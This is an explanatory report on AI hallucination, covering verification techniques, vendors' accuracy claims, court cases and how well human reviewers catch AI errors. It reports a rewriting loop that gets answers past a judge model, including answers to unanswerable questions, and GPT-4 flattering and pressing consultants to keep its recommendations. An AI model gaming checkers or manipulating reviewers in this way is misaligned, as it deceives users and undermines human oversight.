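GPT-5 did better with BM25 and GPT-4 with E5, so neither search method is better in general, and a customer has to test the whole product. Questions with a false premise, like the one about 30 days, produced high error rates in a separate set written by legal experts.

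An unsupported claim may still be true. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, which should be lower. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the looser rate, so it is hard to tell how many of the claims were false.

If the software rather than the model inserts the links, RAG can guarantee that every linked document exists in the collection, but not that the document supports the answer. HalluHard found that most of the errors remaining with web search were cases where the cited document didn't support the answer.

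### Does the case exist, and does it support the statement?

Software can check whether a cited American case exists, because the citation gives the volume, series and page of a printed report. It can look up "995 F.2d 348" in a database and compare the names. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" that used this reference, which belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* With a complete database, a lookup catches both invented cases and mismatched names. The check is still useful, because 6.57% of the citations GPT-5.1 produced in the paper's drafting test had one of these faults. But free databases have gaps, so a missing entry may only mean that the case is in a subscription database.

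Someone or something has to read the case to find out whether it supports the statement. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs, and inserted errors into half of the brief excerpts. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misstatements of what a case decided, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

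It also raised many false alarms. The researchers report an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines recall R (the share of errors found) with precision P (the share of flags that are real errors):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If both published figures come from the same counts, a recall of 0.844 means that precision was about 0.41, so roughly six in ten flags were false alarms. That share would probably be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test.

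Even an accurately described case may not apply. The 30-day rule exists, concerns appeals and does specify 30 days, but it could still be the wrong rule to cite. Taranukhin and Shwartz list similar problems, such as a dissent presented as binding law, a rule that has since changed and a ruling from another jurisdiction. They wrote 18 sample answers by hand to show that reviewers can label these faults separately. The samples show that checking that a source exists can miss such faults, but not how often real products make them.

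### Models that check other models

A checker model compares an answer with its source and flags whatever the source doesn't support. A corrector, such as the Hallucination Corrector sold by Vectara, then rewrites the flagged parts. OODA Loop's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* gives hallucination rates for several LLMs but no figure for the share of errors the corrector finds.

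An, Bayless and colleagues measured the detection rates of other checkers in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They ran each checker three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents, 186 of which were faulty.

| Checker | Faulty answers caught | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 65.1% | 84.4% |
| RefChecker | 75.4% | 76.0% |
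| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 93.7% | 35.4% |

The Claude judge caught the most faulty answers, but it also rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct ones. Most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a competing product. They made most of the faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, so detection rates for naturally occurring hallucinations may differ.

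A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the first checker misses 20 of them. A second checker that also misses 20% of errors leaves four undetected if its misses are independent of the first's, but all 20 if it misses the same ones.

The AWS results suggest that shared mistakes are common. The single Claude judge wrongly approved 35 of 558 faulty answers, or 6.3%. If three judges made mistakes independently at that rate, the chance of all three approving a given faulty answer would be 0.063³, and they would probably approve none of the 558. But a panel that approved an answer only when all three judges agreed still approved 30. Models learn from much the same text, so they probably misread many clauses in the same way.

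Another problem with correctors is that a model can keep revising an answer until the checker accepts it. In another of An and colleagues' experiments, an LLM rewrote rejected answers up to ten times. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 approved 42.0% of the answers before rewriting and 99.8% after. The approved answers included replies to all 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document. Rewriting can evidently produce wording that the judge accepts even when the document lacks the facts needed to answer.

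*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) concludes that a learned checker can offer only a probability of catching an error.

### Answering fewer questions

A confidence threshold leaves the model's answer unchanged and decides whether to show it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, a small open model that answered factual questions from memory. After drafting an answer, the model judged whether it was true or false. The researchers took z, the difference between its scores for the words "True" and "False", and converted it into a probability:

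p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

They calibrated p by fitting α and β to 500 questions with known answers. The software then showed an answer only if p was above a threshold. They also trained a separate "selector" on 8,000 marked answers to predict which answers were right.

Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the results per 1,000 questions from a quiz set called TriviaQA were:

| Method | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong, among those shown |
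|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 453 | 341 | 42.9% |
| Confidence filter | 156 | 46 | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 264 | 45 | 14.5% |

Compared with the prompt alone, the selector removed about 296 wrong answers and about 189 right ones. Raising its threshold from 65% to 85% roughly halved the share of questions it answered, from about 41% to 21%, but the error rate among those answers fell modestly, from 16.2% to 11.3%.

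The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that the researchers hadn't used to train or calibrate it. At the 85% threshold, fewer than 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were. Under the study's scoring rule, a system that never answered would have scored higher. A partial human review found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct answers in unexpected wording, but it didn't establish that answering was better than abstaining.

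Other filters treat unstable answers as a warning. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined three measures, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is how little the answer changes when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the source. The filter blocks an answer if S is above 0.55. Suppose one document gives a notice period of 30 days and another gives 60, and the model consistently picks 30. If A is 1, P is 0.8 and C is 0.6, S is 0.2 and the filter lets the answer through.

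In Hintsanen's test, the filter let through seven of ten such answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Instructing these models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of them, but each model then also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Using both methods gave hallucination rates of 0% to 4% across three models, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the instruction alone did just as well. The test used old models and only 50 questions, so the 10% rate of needless abstention comes from one question per model.

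### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold so that a limit on errors holds under stated conditions. In one standard version, the developer marks the system's answers to n calibration questions and chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers. The developer then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of wrong answers the system would have shown. With 999 calibration questions and α at 5%, k can be at most 49. The extra 1 allows for the next question. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the wrong answers shown, so the risk is at most 50 in 1,000.

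But as Terven and colleagues point out, this limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers shown. A system that answered only 100 of 1,000 questions and got 50 of those wrong would meet the 5% limit, although half of the answers its users saw would be wrong.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping new questions with old ones would not change their joint probability. A firm that calibrates on standard leases and then takes on a client with unusual ones loses the guarantee. Even without such a change, the limit holds only on average across all kinds of lease.

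### Translating rules into logic

A formal rule check uses a program that works out what follows logically, in place of a second model's opinion. AWS sells such a service as Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains it with a policy on parental leave:

1. An LLM translates the policy into variables and rules. "Full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave" becomes (isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave.
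2. A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave, and a chatbot says yes. Several LLMs separately translate this exchange into isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18 and the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, looks for a case where the rules and facts hold but the claim is false. It finds none, so the result is "valid".

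If the claim contradicts the rules, the result is "invalid". If the claim could be true or false depending on unstated facts, the result is "satisfiable". When too few of the translations agree, the service reports the text as ambiguous.

The solver can catch mistakes that models miss. In one example from An and colleagues, a chatbot tells a senior citizen that $35.40 isn't enough to enter a park in low season. This is wrong, because although the ordinary senior price is $35.75, the park also sells $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total down to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer, but the solver found the cheaper combination.

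The weak point is the translation, which AWS acknowledges "may contain errors". If an LLM turned "more than 12 months" into "less than 12 months", the solver would correctly apply the wrong rule. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that produce the expected verdict but differ in meaning from a reference version. Of the 950 LLM translations in their test set, 260 had this fault, which comparing verdicts can't detect. A model they trained to detect it could usually tell faulty translations from faithful ones, but that model is also a learned checker and still makes mistakes.

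*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a formal grammar instead of a learned checker at this step. The grammar determines what a sentence can mean, and *FOL-Proof* certifies a translation only if it matches one of those readings. If the check is inconclusive, it abstains. A translation of an ambiguous lease clause could still pass with a reading the landlord and tenant never intended.

A "valid" result also covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might find this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service also doesn't block anything, so the customer's software has to act on the result.

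### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It worded the claim as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

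The closest match in AWS's research is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved / all answers checked)

The service approved 10 faulty answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. Linking this figure to the advertised 99% is an inference. The first version of the research paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared three months after the advertisement.

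Soundness is an unusual measure of "accuracy", because a service that approved nothing would score 100%. On the same test, 42.4% of the service's decisions were correct. It approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that approving a wrong answer does more harm than sending a correct one back for revision or passing it to a person.

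The share of approved answers that are wrong depends on how often the customer's chatbot is wrong. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them faulty, and the service performs as it did in the test. It would approve about 18 of the faulty answers and 1,345 of the correct ones, so about 1.3% of its approvals would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for some uses, but more than 8,600 answers would still need revision or human review.

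People can improve the results by correcting the translated policy. After several hours of work on an airline's refund rules, the service approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25.0%, and none of the 18 faulty ones. With so few faulty answers, that result is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 15%.

### Guarantees and remaining errors

| Technique | What it can guarantee | Errors that remain |
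|---|---|---|
| RAG | Linked documents exist in the collection, if the software inserts the links | Wrong, outdated or missing documents, and misread ones |
| Citation lookup | The cited case exists under that name, if the database is complete and correct | Real cases that don't support the statement or don't apply |
| Checker or corrector model | No guarantee for any single answer | Mistakes that the writer and checker share, and correct answers rejected |
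| Confidence threshold | No guarantee without further conditions | Confident mistakes, needless abstentions and poor calibration on new kinds of question |
| Conformal abstention | A limit on wrong answers per question asked, if new questions are exchangeable with the calibration set | A possibly high error rate among the answers shown, or on rare cases |
| Formal rule check | The translated claim follows from the translated rules | Mistranslations, mistakes in the policy itself and anything the variables leave out |

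## What have vendors promised, and did the promises hold?

Vendors' advertisements rarely list the errors that a technique doesn't eliminate. Some vendors promise that a product never hallucinates, while others promise only that it hallucinates less than before. A customer needs different evidence for each claim.

### Four strengths of promise

| Promise | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
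|---|---|---|
| No hallucinations | A proof that covers every possible answer | Nothing, if it is true |
| No invented citations | A check that every citation leads to a real document | Whether the document supports the answer |
| A stated error rate | A definition of an error, and enough independently marked cases like the customer's | Which answers are wrong |
| Fewer errors than before | The same test on the old and new versions | How many errors remain |

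One false answer disproves the claim that a product never hallucinates, but no test can prove it, because the next answer might be wrong. A claim of "fewer errors" is much easier to prove but gives the customer much less information. If the old version of a product got 20% of lease summaries wrong and the new one gets 10% wrong, the vendor can truthfully advertise half as many errors, but a firm that stops checking will still be acting on summaries of which one in ten is wrong.

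Companies also mean different things by "hallucination", so readers can easily mistake a narrow promise for a broad one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. One executive apparently used the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false.

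### How legal vendors reworded their claims

Damien Charlotin, a data scientist and lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods. It had reached 1,598 cases by 9 June 2026, according to Law Gazette (2026). He noticed that people who had filed such material often said they had trusted a vendor's assurances. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), he compared archived copies of vendors' web pages with later ones. He expected to find that they had promised hallucination-free products and later withdrawn the claim.

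| Vendor | Earlier claim | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | "Hallucination-free" linked citations | "Trustworthy" linked citations |
| Casetext | Its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, says it reduces hallucinations and asks users to verify |
| vLex | "Safeguarding against hallucination", with only real cases cited | "Trust but verify" |
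| CourtAid | "Eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" | No repeat of the claim, though the 2023 post is still online |
| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free", in mid-2025 | Phrase dropped, but still implied |

Charlotin concluded that the main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, although most had overclaimed and later retreated, at least implicitly. He found little evidence that Harvey had ever promised hallucination-free output. Harvey announced a reduction in hallucinations in August 2024 and published a benchmark that October. Thomson Reuters did claim that its Westlaw product avoided hallucinations, but in the same piece it advised lawyers to check the sources.

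LexisNexis's claim was also narrower than its headline. In its 2024 post, the company said it was not promising perfection, only that all linked citations were free of hallucination. It has since changed the post's title and removed the opening paragraph, but the page's web address still contains wording from the old title, and a version for Australian customers still has the original text.

At least one lawyer, in an American case, took the promise about links to cover everything the links support. The lawyer quoted the deleted paragraph and said they had relied on Lexis+ AI because of its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". They still had to pay a $3,500 fine and inform the bar. Charlotin doesn't establish that Lexis+ AI produced the faulty material.

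He acknowledges that his method has limits. He could study only written marketing on the web, and salespeople may have promised more. One lawyer described presentations and training sessions in which a vendor called Eve assured the firm that it had safeguards to minimise hallucinations. An edited page also doesn't show why the company changed it. The company might have learned that the claim was false, or its lawyers might have worried that a customer would sue.

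### Testing three legal research products

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested whether the products lived up to such claims. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later keep only the questions the products got wrong. Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts and 22 contained a false premise.

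The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use RAG. For comparison, they asked GPT-4, which answered without retrieving documents. They marked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or cited nothing for its main claims. Another person marked a sample of 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original marks on 85.4% of them.

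Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's product hallucinated on 33% and answered about 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, a rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to only 19%, so only about half of its complete answers were accurate.

These results contradict the broadest claims. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's product. Three months later the researchers found hallucinations in a third of its answers. They asked 202 questions, so chance could move that figure by six or seven percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap. But the claim might have been close to the truth if the executive meant only invented cases.

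LexisNexis's promise about links may well have held. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer with a working link to a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that a product could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every question. They consider misused real sources more dangerous than invented ones, because a lawyer has to open and understand the case to notice the mistake.

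The vendors' weakest promise, that their products would hallucinate less than a general chatbot, held up best. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the comparison favoured them because GPT-4 had no documents to consult and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

### Is the Stanford test out of date?

The vendors objected to the study, but Charlotin notes that they couldn't dispute its main finding that their products sometimes hallucinated. Accuracy was highest on the questions with a false premise, so trick questions don't explain the result.

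A better objection is that the test is outdated, as Charlotin says. He describes people who still cite it against vendors in 2026 as "foolish and cringe". The researchers recognised that they hadn't tested newer models, and he thinks that both legal products and general models have improved greatly since. But he considers it just as foolish to believe that any technique has ended hallucination.

He is right that 17% and 33% shouldn't be used as estimates for products on sale now. But the study also found that a product can cite a real case that doesn't support its answer. HalluHard and the test by Das and colleagues found similar problems in newer models, though neither covered Lexis or Westlaw.

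Outsiders also struggle to get access to the products. Magesh and colleagues report that legal AI products come with far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields. Thomson Reuters had sold Westlaw's product to law firms without making it generally available for research. A customer may therefore have to run its own test, and should check before signing that the contract allows it to test the product and share the results.

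### One severe error per 100,000 summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two figures are equal. Pieces also told hospitals that the software wrote clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

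The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and alleged that its reported hallucination rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The two sides announced a settlement in September 2024, with no financial penalty. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately. The settlement doesn't establish the true rate.

It would have been very hard for either side to prove its case by sampling. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A product with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass this test about 90% of the time, but one with ten times as many errors would still pass 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error:

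(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

Reviewing 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers overlooked half of the severe errors, they would need twice as many summaries. Pieces had generated enough summaries for this, more than 5.4 million, but someone would have had to compare hundreds of thousands of them with the patients' records. If the advertised limit was per summary, 5.4 million summaries could still contain 54 severe errors.

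The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. The wrong dose of a blood thinner in a summary presumably would, but the wrong date for an old X-ray might not. Pieces used a classification that it described as independently developed, and it told The HIPAA Journal that the industry had no common one (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). That is a fair point, but it means a hospital would have needed the company's definitions to interpret the advertised rate.

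To address this problem, the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to explain what any advertised measure means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can instead get confirmation from an outside auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about the data and models behind its products, and about the products' intended uses and known risks. These requirements would help customers judge any vendor's claims, but they bind only Pieces.

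### "Hallucination-free" in 2026

Charlotin describes established legal vendors retreating from the claim that their products don't hallucinate, but other companies still make it. In January 2026, NexLaw's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) called hallucination-free legal AI "the industry standard". Two months later, the Indian company Lexlegis launched a test version of its product in the United States with the same promise, according to BriefGlance's *Lexlegis Enters U.S. Legal AI Arena with 'Hallucination-Free' Vow* (2026). Charlotin also links to two companies that still claim to have no hallucinations. These few examples don't show how common such claims are, but NexLaw is plainly wrong about the industry standard, since the largest vendors no longer make the claim.

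Other companies promise near-perfect accuracy. IMN, a market intelligence company in London, announced in February 2026 that its platform was over 99% factually consistent and "virtually free" of hallucinations. The figure came from the company's own tests, and nobody had published an independent audit when BriefGlance's *IMN Claims 99% AI Accuracy, Tackling Costly 'Hallucination' Crisis* (2026) covered the announcement.

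Rob Goehring, who heads an AI industry group in British Columbia, told Castanet in *End of hallucinations?* that companies cut the risk of hallucinations to near zero by carefully choosing the documents their products use. In the same article, the chief executive of Caseway, a Vancouver company, blames invented cases on general AI services and offers a database of court judgments instead. But Caseway is working with university researchers to keep hallucinations out of its own results, so it evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

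### Promising accuracy and asking customers to check

"Trust but verify" is easier to defend than "hallucination-free", but it means the customer must still pay a lawyer to check every answer. The product may still save time, because checking a citation is often quicker than finding one. In the Stanford test, Westlaw's product also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so a careful user would have had more to check.

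Asking users to verify also gives the vendor a defence when something goes wrong. Google tried this defence in a German case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Two related publishers in Munich objected to summaries that described their business as known for dubious practices and subscription traps. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information.

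LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected the argument on 28 May 2026. It held that a person who makes a false statement isn't excused just because readers could disprove it with more research. The summary made sense by itself and didn't warn that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and open every link. The same reasoning applies to legal products that vendors sell as a way to save research time.

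### Who pays for a mistake?

The answer depends mainly on who made the statement to the person it harmed. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot's reply, he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

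The ruling was one decision by a provincial tribunal about a small sum, so PYMNTS overstates it in concluding that it established companies' liability for what their AI systems state. But a German appeal court has since reached a similar result in a case brought by a consumer association. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a medical practice whose website chatbot had misrepresented its doctors, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The German ruling wasn't final as of June, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

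The Munich case extends a vendor's liability to harm done to people who never used its system. Under earlier German case law, a search engine generally had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation on another company's page. The Munich court treated AI Overviews differently because Google's system wrote new statements. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies in the summary, and the source listed first, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers. Magesh and colleagues found the same fault, a real source that doesn't support the text, in legal products.

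The court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the principle that a company is responsible for its generative system's public output, and cites related decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg.

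However, the court didn't have to decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained. The publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form, and even then Google hadn't compared the summary with its sources. Google disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still argues people can "dig deeper and verify".

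Professionals who use AI in their own work are responsible for its output, as Air Canada was. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing has made a false statement to the court, whichever product wrote it. LexisNexis' *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* reports that a federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 over 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations. Clients can be harmed too. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited cases that didn't exist.

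None of these decisions settles whether a business can recover its loss from the software vendor. The Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay, and Google ran its own system. If a firm's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong notice period, the firm may have to compensate the tenant and then check whether its contract with the vendor lets it claim the money back. An advertised error rate is much more useful to the firm if the contract includes it, defines an error, and provides a remedy if the actual rate is higher.

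Insurance is another way to shift the cost. In May 2025 the insurance market Lloyd's of London launched policies for losses from AI errors, sold through the start-up Armilla. According to PYMNTS, they cover court claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or another outsider. A buyer could judge from the price and exclusions how risky an insurer thinks a product is, but the existence of such policies doesn't show that errors are rare, since insurers also cover bad drivers. The policies might not cover a firm that misreads its own lease and pays six months' extra rent, because nobody is suing the firm.

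## How many errors does human review catch?

A firm that may have to pay for mistakes in a lease summary has good reason to catch them before it acts on them. Vendors that ask customers to "trust but verify" assume that the customers' reviewers can catch such mistakes.

Suppose a firm uses a model to write 10,000 summaries, 2% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches and fixes 70% of the wrong ones. That removes 140 of the 200 errors and leaves 60. Reviewers can also add errors by changing summaries that were right. If they did this to 1% of the 9,800 correct summaries, the firm would end up with 60 + 98 = 158 wrong ones, only 42 fewer than before the review. If they did it to more than about 1.4%, the firm would have fewer errors without the review.

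The catch rate may also fall as the model improves. When the share of wrong summaries drops from 2% to 0.5%, the number of correct ones the reviewer reads for each error rises from 49 to 199. After a long run of correct summaries, it is hard to keep checking carefully. The remaining errors are probably more plausible too, because a stronger model is less likely to invent a clause than to misapply a real one. If the catch rate dropped to 40%, the reviewer would miss 30 of the 50 remaining errors. That is half as many missed errors as before, although the model would make only a quarter as many errors.

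This worry is plausible but has not been measured. Several of the main experiments on automation bias use AI advice that is wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, so they can't show how well people check a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

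Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the entire difference came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on those cases. But no group worked without the model, so the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

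Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

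| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which the AI alone did better than most of them. Seeing its output did not improve their readings on average, because they gave it too little weight. A reviewer in the lease example would make the same mistake by changing correct summaries.

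Some results from more realistic settings are milder. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have made some of the same mistakes unaided. The AI was also an image model, not a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another trial, in which physicians with a chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but the trial didn't test how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

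### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested 1,372 people across three experiments, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

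Participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI's answer was correct and 31.5% when the answer was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

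When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and some participants would have given it without help. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes questions on which participants never opened the chat.

The participants weren't professionals checking work in their own field, and most had nothing at stake. In the third experiment, some earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the AI gave them, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. So people can check more carefully when they have a reason to, but this group still accepted more than half of the errors.

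### Asking the model to defend its answer

Reviewers sometimes check an answer by questioning the model that wrote it. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied this at Boston Consulting Group, where consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 consultants took part and wrote 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the output.

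When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but kept the recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

This seems to contradict the evidence that models sycophantically give in to users. That may be because a sycophantic model is agreeing with something the user suggested, whereas many of the consultants only asked for clarification or justification. In both cases the model's reply depends on how the user asks, so it is poor evidence of whether the original answer was right.

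GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. Walsh also doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of the model's arguments. The study gives a good reason not to rely on the model's defence of its own answer, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion of Hila Lifshitz of Warwick, one of the researchers, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A lawyer who checks an answer against the lease isn't relying on the model's defence.

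### When doctors and a model did better together

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that retrieves medical documents and cites them. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

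The 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Only one physician did worse with the assistant.

Physicians were more likely to change their answer when a source seemed to support the assistant, whether the assistant was right or wrong. When the physician was wrong and the assistant was right, physicians switched 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support the assistant's answer and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last two groups are small. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive sources at random, so some of the wrong answers with convincing sources may have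 been harder to reject even without them.

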